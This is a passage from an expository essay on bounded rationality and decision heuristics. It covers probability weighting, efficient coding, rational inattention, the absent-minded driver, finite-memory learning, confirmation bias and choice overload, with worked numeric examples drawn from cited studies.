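The distortion also makes unlikely prizes look more likely, which can be expensive. A $5 ticket with a 1% chance of $400 is worth $4 on average, but it seems worth $8 to someone who treats 1% as 2%. State lotteries now offer huge prizes every week, but according to the American Economic Association's *Can it be rational to overweight very unlikely events?* (2016), Steiner and Stewart assume that such prizes were rare in the environment where people evolved, so this error seldom mattered then.

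The forager's bias also depends on most hunts being bad. If three days in four were 90% days, he would do better to add four points than to subtract them. Researchers could therefore test the theory by giving people long experience of mostly good gambles and seeing whether the distortion weakens or reverses. If it does neither, the distortion may be left over from an earlier environment, or it may be a mistake.

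The forager could do just as well with undistorted estimates if he hunted only when his chances felt higher than 92%. Smith (2006) similarly recommended that professional decision analysts adjust their estimates by Bayes' rule before choosing the option that looks best. Distorting the probability is the best policy only if the part of the brain that decides can't make the correction itself.

### Spending precision where values are common

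So far, the amount of noise has been fixed, but an agent may also be able to choose where to be precise. Suppose a buyer's brain can tell apart only 12 levels of value. The things she sees are worth between $0 and $100 to her, but most are worth between $10 and $20. If the levels were evenly spaced, each would cover more than $8, and most of what she sees would fall into two of them. She would do better with ten levels between $10 and $20, one below and one above. She could then tell $13 from $15, although $30 and $90 would feel the same.

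Neuroscientists call this efficient coding. It makes judgments depend on context, because the best levels depend on which values are common. Woodford describes recordings in which monkeys' brain cells fired less for the same amount of juice when the amounts on offer covered a wider range. Frydman and Jin found a similar effect when people had to decide quickly whether a number was above or below 65. For numbers close to 65, people were slower and made more mistakes when the numbers came from a wider range. People's choices between lotteries also became more random when payoffs varied more.

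Glimcher, in *Efficiently irrational* (2022), argues that the brain limits its precision because precision uses energy. An adult eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, and the brain uses about 400 of them. Glimcher imagines a brain that is ten times as precise and uses ten times the energy. It would choose the best chocolate bar more reliably, but it would need another 3,600 kilocalories a day, almost tripling the food its owner has to eat. Evolution should therefore stop improving precision when the benefit of fewer mistakes no longer justifies the extra energy, even if some choices remain inconsistent.

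Glimcher's proposed mechanism is divisive normalisation, in which the brain divides the signal for each option by a total that includes the others:

R₁ = V₁^α / (M + Σ wᵢ Vᵢ^α)

V₁ is the value of option 1, and R₁ is how strongly the brain cells representing it fire. M tracks what is usual, the sum covers the options on offer, and α and the weights w control the shape of the response. If α and the weights are 1 and M is 10, snacks worth 10 and 8 produce signals of 0.357 and 0.286, a gap of 0.071. Adding a third snack worth 7 lowers the signals to 0.286 and 0.229 and the gap to 0.057. The better snack still has the stronger signal, but the same noise will now reverse the order more often, so adding the least valuable snack makes the choice between the other two less reliable.

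Evidence for this effect is mixed. One study did not find it, and a reanalysis of the same data found a weaker effect than expected in most participants. The basic formula also can't account for people consistently reversing their preference between two options, as Glimcher acknowledges, so it doesn't fully explain decoy effects.

The evidence that people adapt to what is usual seems stronger. In one experiment, hungry people said how much they would pay for each of 30 snacks, an average of about 70 cents each. They then bid repeatedly on only the ten snacks they liked least. When all 30 returned, their bids were about 10% higher than before, and the difference faded over the next few dozen bids. Adapting to snacks they liked less made ordinary ones seem better. People who had adapted to their favourite snacks bid less afterwards.

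An efficient system that adapts slowly would behave this way, but the behaviour does not show that the system is efficient. Glimcher's energy calculation illustrates the trade-off but does not measure it, because nobody knows how much energy a more consistent choice of snack would need. Glimcher also lists as open questions which values people encounter in real life and which formula would be best for them. Almost any response curve is efficient for some mixture of values, so a convincing test has to measure the mixture, predict the curve from it, then change the mixture and check whether the curve changes as predicted.

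Even an efficient compromise can be disastrous in an unusual case. Glimcher opens with Nick Leeson, a trader who took bigger risks as his losses grew and bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995 by losing £827 million. If the brain's precision is a good compromise, it is good for the decisions that people and their ancestors usually faced.

### Paying for attention

Attention can be a matter of choice even within one decision. Rational inattention is the theory that agents choose what to attend to by weighing the value of information against its cost. In a common version, the agent has a default, which gives each action a a probability p₀(a), and pays to depart from it. It chooses new probabilities p(a) to maximise:

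Σ p(a) U(a) − k Σ p(a) ln[ p(a) / p₀(a) ]

U(a) is the payoff of action a. The second sum measures how far the new probabilities are from the default, and k is the price of each unit of information. The agent should make an action more likely until the extra payoff no longer covers the extra cost of information, which gives:

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(U(a)/k) / Σ p₀(b) exp(U(b)/k)

The sum covers every available action b. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) attributes the rule to Christopher Sims and to Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay. As k approaches zero, the agent always takes the best action, and as k becomes very large, it sticks to its default.

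Suppose the woman choosing health insurance has narrowed her list to two plans. One will save her $100 more than the other, but she has no idea which. Her default is therefore 50% for each, and reading about them costs her $50 per unit of information. The rule gives the better plan a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. Her options compare as follows:

| Policy | Chance of the better plan | Average saving | Cost of information | Net |
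|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 50% | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |
| Read some | 88% | $88.08 | $16.39 | $71.69 |
| Read until certain | 100% | $100.00 | $34.66 | $65.34 |

At $30 an hour, she should read for 33 minutes instead of the 69 minutes she would need to be certain. Over many such choices, she would take the worse plan 12% of the time, with no pattern obvious to an observer. She would make these errors because avoiding them would cost her more than they do, not because she adds randomness on purpose.

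If only $20 were at stake, she should read very little and be right about 60% of the time. If she were already 90% sure which plan was better, she should not read at all, because at this price the best she could do by reading from scratch is 88%. She should therefore make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise or information gets cheaper. A person who makes as many mistakes over $10,000 as over $20, with the same information at the same price, is not following this rule.

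Other orderly patterns are weaker evidence of good choices. Economists often see buying as rational if people buy less of something when its price rises, after compensation for the lost purchasing power. Bhandari proved that anyone who follows the exponential rule will do this on average, whatever U is, even if U measures how much the buyer likes the logo.

### The same errors without any risk

If people misjudge gambles because they process the numbers imprecisely, they should make similar errors when the numbers are the same but there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contain $25 and ten are empty. In the lottery version, the participant gets the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, the participant gets the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50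 for certain. Because the mirror has no risk, attitudes to risk cannot justify valuing it at any other amount.

Participants valued each set by going down a list of fixed payments that rose in $1 steps and marking where they began to prefer the payment. With lotteries, the 184 people in the main online experiment showed the usual pattern of overvaluing 10% and 25% chances of winning $25 and undervaluing 75% and 90% chances. They made the opposite errors with losses. They also demanded extra compensation for gambles that mixed gains with losses, a pattern psychologists call loss aversion.

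They treated the mirrors in much the same way. The first pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Oprea classified 82% of participants as showing the patterns in mirrors, and 14% as showing them only in lotteries. He concluded that much of what economists call a taste for or against risk is a mistake caused by complexity, the effort of working out what something is worth. He allows that such mistakes may be optimal once that effort is taken into account.

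Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, blame a confusing experiment instead. About 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, and they chose a plainly worse option five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued the mirrors at or near their true value but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries.

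Confused people can produce the pattern without a systematic view of the values. Suppose a list runs from $0 to $25 and one answer in five is picked from it at random. Random answers average $12.50, so a mirror worth $2.50 gets an average value of $4.50, and one worth $22.50 gets $20.50. People appear to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, even though four answers in five are exactly right.

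Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. He also objects to using the median. Among people who made no errors on those questions, average valuations of mirrors still differed from the true values in the usual direction in every task (p < 0.001). About 75% of the deviations were in that direction, and the correlation between lottery and mirror valuations remained.

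These replies show that some people who understood the rules still misvalued the mirrors, but not why. One possible reason is carelessness. Most of the list is above $2.50, so a careless answer about a mirror worth $2.50 is much more likely to be too high than too low, which is the usual direction of error. People who are careless with mirrors are probably also careless with lotteries, which would produce a correlation between the two. The median result is a serious problem for the strongest reading of Oprea's experiment, because it suggests that a typical person who understood the task treated risk differently from arithmetic. So 97% is probably too high an estimate of how much of the pattern comes from complexity.

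Oprea's participants may also have had little reason to be accurate. They valued 28 sets each and had a 20% chance of being paid for one randomly chosen row of one list. If a list had 25 rows, someone who valued the $22.50 mirror at about $20.50 lost about a twentieth of a cent on average. Almost any effort to avoid that loss would not be worth making, so a rough guess could be the sensible choice even for someone who could easily do the multiplication.

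If the errors are a way of saving effort, they should shrink when accuracy pays more. In another version of the experiment, Oprea offered 113 university students incentives five times as large, and the pattern was substantially weaker for both lotteries and mirrors. But the students also had more mathematical training than the online participants and received more instruction, so the higher pay may not explain the difference. A cleaner test would vary only the pay, using the same people.

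## Can biased or random behaviour help an agent with little memory?

An agent can also forget information. If it knows that it forgets, it can sometimes do better by choosing at random, or by sticking to an opinion when the evidence turns against that opinion.

### The absent-minded driver

A driver sits in a bar late at night, planning his way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows he won't remember, when he reaches one, whether he has already passed the other. Piccione and Rubinstein invented this case in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) and assumed that he can't leave himself a note.

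The driver can't carry out the plan "continue, then exit", because he never knows which exit he is at. He has only two fixed plans. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But suppose he decides at each exit by chance, continuing with probability p:

expected payoff = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The best p is 2/3, which raises the payoff to 4/3. He then gets home two times in nine, whereas a fixed plan would never get him home.

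He has to randomise at each exit. If he tosses a coin once in the bar and sticks to the result, he is following one of the two fixed plans, so he can't average more than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein also give a proof, first published by Isbell in 1957, that randomising can help only an agent that may face the same decision twice without knowing it. An agent that forgets only other things, such as a fact it learned earlier, gains nothing from randomising.

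The driver can want to change his plan when he reaches an exit, even though he has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would reach one. Suppose he decides in the bar to continue at every exit. When he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 2 on average, twice what his plan gives him. The problem remains if he randomises with p = 2/3. When he reaches an exit, he should think there is a 60% chance that it is the first, and if he could now reset p for both exits, he would choose 1/3.

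Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not conflict. The driver at an exit can change only what he does there. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, which gives him a 0.6 chance of being at the first exit and a 0.4 chance of being at the second. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

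### Two reasons to randomise

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, argues that the usual case against randomising is right for an agent without limits but fails for real agents in two ways. That case is that a coin toss between two actions is worth the average of the two, so it can't be worth more than the better one.

One reason to randomise is that working out the best action can be too costly. A footballer taking a penalty has no time to predict the goalkeeper. By choosing a side at random, he has an even chance of wrong-footing the goalkeeper, however clever the goalkeeper is. With more time he might find something better. (An agent that decides from one or two samples also looks random, but only as a by-product of saving time.)

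The other reason is finite memory, which would apply even if thinking took no time or effort. Icard imagines a driver who will come to 35 stop signs at empty junctions. At each sign there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and the driver loses 20 points if he gets a ticket. Stopping also wears out the car, and the wear compounds, so he loses 1.1 to the power K points if he stops K times. On average, he loses 28.1 points if he always stops and 71 if he never does. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip any three, which loses 27.1 points on average, but he has to remember how many he has skipped. If he can't, he can skip each sign with a probability of 10%, which loses 27.4 points on average. The saving is small, but it is about 70% of what he would save with a perfect memory.

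Random behaviour can help more in other cases. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to know how many different people ate there last year, but can't store thousands of names. She randomly picks a formula that turns any name into a number between 0 and 1, and remembers only the smallest number it has produced. A returning customer's name gives the same number, so repeat visits change nothing. If the smallest number is 0.001, she has had roughly 1,000 different customers. Icard reports that without randomness, no method with so little memory can even approximate the right answer in every case.

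There is some evidence that animals randomise when their memory is too limited for a fixed pattern. In a 1993 experiment that Icard describes, Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for pecking a left key and a right key in a balanced way. When the birds had to use both keys equally often, they learned to alternate. When they had to use all four two-peck sequences equally often, they learned to repeat LLRR. When they had to use all eight three-peck sequences equally often, the best pattern was to repeat LLLRLRRR, but none of them learned it. Almost all of them pecked in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from tossing a coin, which balances the sequences nearly as well over a long session. But the eight-peck pattern is hard to discover as well as to remember, so the pigeons may have been randomising for either of Icard's reasons.

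### Remembering only a verdict

An agent that learns from a long stream of evidence is in much the same position as the absent-minded driver. It can't store everything it has seen, so it keeps returning to the same few states of mind. *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) works out how well such an agent can decide which of two hypotheses is true. The agent receives one signal at a time and has m memory states. Its next state can depend only on its present state and the latest signal.

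Suppose a shop manager wants to know whether a courier is good or bad. A good courier delivers 1% of parcels late and a bad one 10%, and the two are equally likely. (Icard uses these numbers in an example about coins.) The manager has two memory states, so she remembers only her current verdict. If she switches to "bad" at the first late parcel and never switches back, she is right 68% of the time after 100 parcels, but only about half the time after 500, because even a good courier is late eventually. If she switches back to "good" whenever a parcel is on time, she is right about 55% of the time.

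She would do much better if she switched back to thinking the courier was good at random, after about 3% of punctual parcels. A good courier would then usually regain her good opinion before the next late parcel, and a bad one usually would not. She would be right about 77% of the time, however many parcels arrived.

Hellman and Cover proved that this is the best she can do. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the lowest long-run error is:

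P* = 1 / (γ^((m − 1)/2) + 1)

A punctual parcel, the strongest evidence for a good courier, is 1.1 times as likely from a good courier as from a bad one. A late parcel, the strongest evidence for a bad courier, is 0.1 times as likely. γ is the ratio of these two numbers, 1.1 / 0.1 = 11. With two memory states, the lowest error is 23%.

Randomising can save a lot of memory. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any number of states, there are problems where every fixed rule with that many states does little better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right. For example, suppose a good courier is late once in a million parcels and a bad one once in a thousand. A manager with two states, trust and distrust, could judge a courier correctly 97% of the time by switching to distrust after a late parcel and switching back with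 a small probability after each punctual one. If she instead switched back after a fixed run of punctual parcels, she would have to count almost 3,000 of them to do as well.

However, a few bits can store many states. Two bits can store four states, and twelve can store 4,096. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for any given problem, a fixed rule with a certain number of extra bits beats the best random rule, and that this number doesn't depend on the size of the memory. He also noted that a computer may need extra memory to produce random numbers. Randomising is therefore most useful to an agent that can't add even a little memory.

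### Why a forgetful agent should be stubborn

In 2014 the economist Andrea Wilson used a similar model to explain biases in how people handle information. After each signal, her agent has a small chance of having to act. She looked for the agent's best rule and asked how it would look to an outsider. Liu and Miao (2025), in *Asymmetric Rationality*, compare her results with Hellman and Cover's. In both models, an agent following the best rule changes state only after the strongest signals and rarely leaves the most extreme states.

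Suppose a woman wants to know whether a restaurant is good, and each review she reads is right 60% of the time. She has four memory states: surely bad, probably bad, probably good and surely good. A good review moves her one state up and a bad review moves her one state down. If she follows this rule strictly, she is right 69% of the time in the long run. If she instead ignores nine out of ten reviews that disagree with her when she is sure, she is right 76% of the time. Ignoring even more of them could bring her close to 77%, the limit for four states.

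This works because the extreme states have more evidence behind them. The restaurant has a 77% chance of being good when she is in "surely good", but only a 60% chance when she is in "probably good". Ignoring most contrary reviews raises the share of time she spends in the two extreme states from 54% to 92%.

Her stubbornness also makes the order of the evidence matter. If she starts in one of the middle states and reads three good reviews followed by three bad ones, there is an 81% chance that she ends up with a favourable opinion. If she reads the bad reviews first, the chance is 19%. Someone who remembered all six reviews would be undecided in both cases.

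Ignoring evidence is the best use of her memory only while the restaurant stays the same. The table gives her accuracy if the restaurant sometimes switches between good and bad:

| When she is sure | Never switches | Switches every 100 reviews on average | Switches every 20 reviews on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to every contrary review | 69% | 68% | 65% |
| Ignores nine in ten contrary reviews | 76% | 67% | 57% |

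Stubbornness no longer helps her if the restaurant changes once every 100 reviews. Frequent changes leave a stubborn reviewer not much better off than guessing, because she needs about 17 reviews on average to take the first step away from an opinion that has become wrong. A forgetful agent should therefore be less stubborn in a faster-changing world, and researchers could test whether people are.

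A forgetful agent's biases can also simply make it perform worse. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated agents that had to look at an object, remember it and walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. Their memories faded or became corrupted, and the agents made the best choice given what they seemed to remember. Poor memory biased their beliefs, and the bias did not compensate for it. So finding that a biased person has a poor memory does not show that the bias helps.

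### Overweighting good news about one's own choices

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for several habits, including looking for evidence that agrees with one's opinion and giving it too much weight. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) mention research by Goette, Han and Leung that linked information overload to more confirmation bias. They also review simulations in which some form of the bias is useful.

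Several of these simulations use reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each option from the rewards it brings. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) studied agents that learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices than from outcomes that don't.

Suppose a man chooses between two cafés every day, and a friend who visits the other one tells him how it was. A visit to café A is good 60% of the time and a visit to café B 40% of the time. If he adjusts his estimates a little after each visit, giving good visits a weight of g and bad ones a weight of b, his estimate for a café that is good with probability p settles around:

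V = pg / (pg + (1 − p)b)

With equal weights his estimates are correct, at 60% and 40%. Now suppose he prefers A and gives 1.4 times as much weight to visits that confirm his preference, which are good visits to A and bad visits to B. His estimates settle around 68% and 32%. Both are wrong, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 35, so if he makes random errors when he compares the cafés, he will choose the worse one less often. Selective integration protects an agent from late noise in the same way.

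But he may have started with a run of bad luck at A and come to prefer B. If he gives confirming news three times the weight of disconfirming news, his estimates settle around 67% for B and 33% for A, and he may never find out that he is wrong. With a weight of 1.4, they move towards 48% for B and 52% for A, so he discovers his mistake. The threshold in this example is a weight of 1.5, which also determines whether he would notice if the two cafés swapped chefs.

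This may be why moderation seems to matter in groups too. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) simulated groups of learning agents and found that a moderate confirmation bias can improve the group's decisions, depending on how scarce rewards are.

As with selective integration, a biased learner beats an unbiased one only if the unbiased one can't amplify its signals instead. The man could keep correct estimates and magnify the difference between them when making a choice, which would protect him from noise without trapping him in a wrong opinion. Brody and colleagues add that studies of people don't always find that the bias adapts to the rewards on offer, as it should if it were a good solution to this problem.

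### Choosing sources that agree with you

Brody and colleagues' own argument concerns an agent that updates its beliefs correctly but prefers to consult sources that lean towards what it already thinks.

Ordinary probability theory can justify this preference in some cases. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that energy prices will rise. A neutral newspaper gets such questions right 70% of the time. If it predicts a fall, her confidence drops to 63%, so she still expects a rise, and reading it can't change her decision. Another newspaper leans towards predicting rises. It predicts a rise 95% of the time when prices will rise and 60% of the time when they will not. If this newspaper predicts a fall, she should change her mind, because it rarely predicts a fall when prices will rise. By following it she will be right 84% of the time, compared with 80% if she reads the neutral newspaper or nothing.

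In Brody and colleagues' model, the agent can choose any degree of leaning, and it chooses the source that minimises its chance of error. An agent with no opinion should choose a neutral source, and the surer it becomes, the more partisan its source should be. If it chooses well every time, its chance of error after n readings is:

error = ½ [1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)cⁿ)]

Here p is the agent's initial belief in one of the hypotheses, and c is between 0 and 1 and is lower when the hypotheses are easier to tell apart. In the main example, c is about 0.85, and an agent that starts undecided has a 6% chance of error after nine readings, compared with 11% for an agent that reads a neutral source nine times.

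An agent that chooses its sources needs about half as many readings as one that uses a neutral source. The error falls exponentially in both cases, but twice as fast when the agent chooses. This advantage is much smaller than Brody and colleagues suggest when they contrast the exponential fall from choosing sources with what they describe as a very slow fall from a single source. Their comparison also leaves out an agent that switches sources by some other rule.

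They also claim that the agent in their model needs less memory. An agent that always reads the same source must count the reports on each side, while theirs needs only the latest report, because it chose that report's source based on all the earlier reports. But the formula contains n, so the agent must also know how many reports it has read.

The model assumes that the sources are incompatible, meaning that reading newspaper A and then B can leave a person with different beliefs from reading B and then A. Brody and colleagues describe this with the mathematics of quantum theory, though they don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. People's answers do sometimes depend on the order of the questions, but that doesn't show that newspapers combine exactly as the formula requires. Brody and colleagues also assume that no source is deceptive, and warn that the bias can be harmful when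 some are.

The agent in the model also differs from the stubborn people described in most accounts of confirmation bias. It picks sources that favour its current view, but a single contrary report from one of them can reverse its belief. After nine readings it may be 94% sure that prices will rise, yet if the tenth report disagrees, it becomes 95% sure that they won't. The argument therefore doesn't justify reading only friendly newspapers and then dismissing any doubts they raise.

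Some apparent stubbornness is not a bias, because a person with a strong opinion should change it slowly, as Brody and colleagues point out. If the woman reading restaurant reviews had a perfect memory and began 96% sure that a restaurant was good, she would need to read eight bad reviews in a row before Bayes' rule implied that it was probably bad.

### When to stop listening

A forgetful agent has another reason to be stubborn if the person supplying the evidence wants a particular decision. In Liu and Miao's model, a well-informed sender tries to persuade a receiver that has only a few memory states. For example, a company may know whether its drug works but want a regulator to approve it either way. Suppose half of such drugs work and each trial gives the right answer 60% of the time. The company can't fake a result, but after each trial it decides whether to run another. When the company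 stops, the regulator acts on its own current memory state.

If the regulator used the four-state rule from the restaurant example, the company could run trials until the regulator reached "surely good" and then stop. The regulator would always reach that state eventually, so it would approve every drug and be right 50% of the time instead of 76%. A regulator that remembered everything would see the long list of failures before the lucky run.

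Liu and Miao proved that the regulator can't do better than to have two final states, one for approval and one for rejection, and to reject the drug if the company stops running trials before the regulator reaches either. The company then gains nothing by stopping early, so it keeps running trials until the regulator reaches one of them. After that, the regulator ignores all further evidence, even if it is free and informative.

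With three memory states, the regulator decides after the first trial and is right 60% of the time. With five, it can be undecided, leaning either way, or have made a final decision either way. If it always makes its decision final when another result supports the way it is leaning, it is right 69% of the time. If each such result has only a one-in-ten chance of making the decision final, it is right 76% of the time, and with even lower chances it can approach 77%.

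That is also the limit for four states when the evidence comes from a neutral source. Liu and Miao proved this in general, so guarding against a biased sender has the same effect on the receiver as losing exactly one memory state.

The drawback of this protection is that the regulator makes some mistakes it will never correct. Because the regulator hesitates at random, two identical regulators that see the same trials can also reach opposite final decisions. Liu and Miao suggest that voters who ignore the news after making up their minds may be behaving optimally for the same reason.

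This argument has a stronger basis than the one about cafés, because the proof compares the rule with every other rule that uses the same number of states. But it assumes that the regulator can commit to its rule in advance and that the truth never changes. If new side effects appeared after ten years, a regulator that had stopped considering evidence would miss them, but reopening decisions would give companies another chance to wait for a lucky run.

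Whether people stop listening for this reason is an open question. Liu and Miao speculate that people may have evolved to deal with manipulative sources and so treat honest ones the same way. They know of no experiment on this kind of indecision that distinguishes manipulative sources from honest ones. An experimenter could give two groups identical evidence, tell only one group that the source profits from their decision, and see which group stops listening first.

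## When does a shortcut pay, and when does it backfire?

A regulator that ignores new evidence once it has decided on a drug does well while the drug stays the same and badly if new side effects appear. How well most shortcuts work also depends on the situation. The conditions psychologists have studied most closely are the time available, the number of options, and how much the options' attributes differ in importance.

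### Ten rules against the clock

Payne, Bettman and Johnson simulated ten ways of choosing in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986; journal version 1988). Each problem had two, five or eight options with two, five or eight attributes. The values were random, and each attribute had a weight for its importance.

The most thorough rule, weighted adding, multiplies each value by its weight and picks the option with the highest total, which counts as the best option by definition. Four of the shortcuts matter most here:

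- Lexicographic choice picks the option that does best on the most important attribute, much like take-the-best, and goes on to the next attribute only to break a tie.
- Equal weighting adds up the values and ignores the weights.
- Elimination by aspects discards every option below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute, until one option is left.
- Screening then adding eliminates options until at most three are left, then uses weighted adding.

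Payne and colleagues measured effort by counting steps, such as reading a value or adding two numbers. Weighted adding took about 28 steps for two options with two attributes and 400 for eight options with eight attributes. They then stopped every rule after 150, 100 or 50 steps. If a rule was adding up values when it was stopped, they used the best option so far. If it was eliminating options, they picked at random from those left. In the table, 100 is the score of the best option and 0 is the average score of a random pick. An example of "similar" weights is 22, 26, 24 and 28%, and an example of "unequal" weights is 3, 2, 9 and 86%.

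| Rule | Average steps | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 steps | Unequal weights, no limit | Unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 160 | 100 | 28 | 100 | 28 |
| Screening then adding | 105 | 84 | 43 | 79 | 48 |
| Elimination by aspects | 88 | 67 | 49 | 66 | 65 |
| Equal weighting | 85 | 89 | 72 | 67 | 55 |
| Lexicographic choice | 60 | 69 | 47 | 90 | 59 |

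With 50 steps, lexicographic choice beat weighted adding regardless of the weights. With 100 steps, it won 90 to 80 when the weights were unequal but lost 69 to 80 when they were similar. With 150 steps, weighted adding did at least as well in every case.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose the values of each attribute follow the same bell curve and are unrelated to one another. An agent that looks only at the most important attribute gets this share of the possible gain over a random pick:

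share = w₁ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

If there are five attributes with weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, choosing by the most important attribute alone gets 95% of the possible gain. If every weight is 0.2, choosing by any one attribute gets 45%. Now suppose there are eight options and the agent has time to read only ten of the 40 values. Reading two options in full and taking the better one would get 40% of the possible gain. Reading only the most important attribute of all eight options, or any one attribute if the weights are equal, takes less time and does better in both cases, though only slightly when the weights are equal.

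When Payne and colleagues removed the random options that were worse than another option on every attribute, equal weighting fell from 89 to 41 with similar weights and from 67 to 27 with unequal ones. Lexicographic choice hardly changed, scoring 67 and 90 after the removal. Without these options, an option that is strong on one attribute tends to be weak on another, so the simple totals are close together and the weights decide which option is best. Competition may remove such products from real markets too, so equal weighting could do worse in shops than its scores in the table suggest.

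### Do people switch rules?

Payne and colleagues then watched 16 students at Duke University choose between gambles. Each problem offered four gambles with the same four probabilities and prizes of up to $9.99. The computer hid every number until the student moved the cursor over it, so the researchers could see what each student looked at and in what order. Half of the 40 problems had a 15-second limit, whereas students in pilot tests had taken about 50 seconds without a limit.

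Under the limit, students looked at about 17 numbers instead of 35 and spent less time on each. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome (40% instead of 37%). There was only weak evidence that they shifted from reading one gamble at a time towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome (p = 0.059).

Students responded much more clearly to the probabilities. When one outcome was far likelier than the rest, they spent 44% of their time on it instead of 34%, and compared across gambles much more. This is the better evidence of skill, because every rule takes the same number of steps whatever the probabilities are, so saving effort can't explain why students switched. They seem to have noticed which shortcut would be accurate.

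Students also improved with practice when rushed, from 33% of the possible gain in the first 20 problems to 63% in the last 20. When not rushed, they got 63% in the first 20 and 61% in the last 20. They may have learned better rules, or just become quicker at using the display. Payne and colleagues point out that, in the rushed problems with unequal probabilities, students who compared across gambles did better in the second half, but the correlation was only 0.20 and not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

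In a second experiment, ten students with a 25-second limit worked faster but did not change their search order in response. Payne and colleagues proposed that people under pressure first speed up, then skip the less important facts, and change rules only if that isn't enough. This is only a reasonable guess, since the experiments had 26 students in total. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* later found that the best description of people's choices used all four available features when they had no time limit, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure.

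### Fewer facts can take longer

In the simulation every step takes the same time, but for people that is often untrue. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, taught people either tallying or take-the-best and then tested them with and without a two-second deadline. Participants saw seven invented statistics about two countries and predicted which country's economy would produce more the following year. The two rules gave opposite answers on every trial, so the researchers could measure how often people followed the rule they had learned.

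In the first experiment, which had 206 participants, a tick or a red cross showed which country was ahead on each statistic, and the statistics changed places on every trial. Tallying was faster than take-the-best, even though it needed all seven statistics and take-the-best needed at most three. The deadline hardly affected tallying, but people using take-the-best had to search for the right statistic, and they followed their rule far less often under the deadline. Only a version of the rule that used the single best cue predicted their hurried choices better than chance. Take-the-best was also harder to learn. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love excluded 26 of the 99 people using take-the-best, but only one of the 107 using tallying, for poor practice scores or too many missed deadlines.

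The second experiment, with 194 new participants, listed the statistics in order of importance and replaced the symbols with words such as "better" and "worse". The result reversed, with take-the-best now faster and the deadline hurting tallying more. In both experiments the deadline's effect differed greatly between the two rules (η² = 0.65 in the first and 0.44 in the second, where 0.14 is usually considered large).

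The second experiment changed both the order and the symbols, so we can't tell how much each mattered. The experimenters also told people which rule to use, so the results don't show which one people would choose for themselves. But they do suggest that a rule using fewer facts isn't always quicker. The woman choosing between 28 health plans could apply a one-fact rule almost instantly to a list sorted by price, but it would be slow if she had to find the price on page nine of each brochure.

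Combining facts can be hard even when they are all in plain view. Pachur (2022) found evidence that the effort this takes can be enough to favour a rule based on a few important facts.

### Too many options

In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment at a tasting table in an upscale grocery shop. Of the people who stopped there, 30% bought a jam when the table held six kinds, but only 3% did when it held 24. Psychologists call this choice overload. It is puzzling on the classical view, because an agent that can ignore the extra jams should never be worse off for having them.

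*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets had seven options on average and the large ones 34. The larger sets did an average of 0.02 standard deviations of harm (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is practically nothing. A repeat of the jam experiment with 504 shoppers in Germany found no harm either. Published articles reported more harm than unpublished manuscripts, and more recent experiments found less than older ones.

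An average of zero can conceal large effects in opposite directions, and the results did vary more than chance would explain. Some of the individual comparisons that Scheibehenne and colleagues list fit the idea that overload depends on how much an agent has to process (positive numbers mean that the larger set did harm):

| Experiment | Condition | Harm from more options |
|---|---|---|
| 30 pencils against 6 | One attribute described | −0.12 |
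| | Six attributes described | 0.81 |
| 30 music players against 6 | Four attributes described | −0.28 |
| | Nine attributes described | 0.54 |
| 16 chocolates against 4 | People had a clear ideal | −0.36 |
| | People had no clear ideal | 0.72 |
| 30 chocolates against 6 | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| | Time pressure | 1.21 |

Someone choosing among thirty pencils has 180 facts to consider if each pencil is described by six attributes, but 30 if each is described by one. Someone who knows what they want can discard most of the options at once. But these experiments were small (the last had 21 people in each condition), and Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify any set of conditions that reliably produces choice overload.

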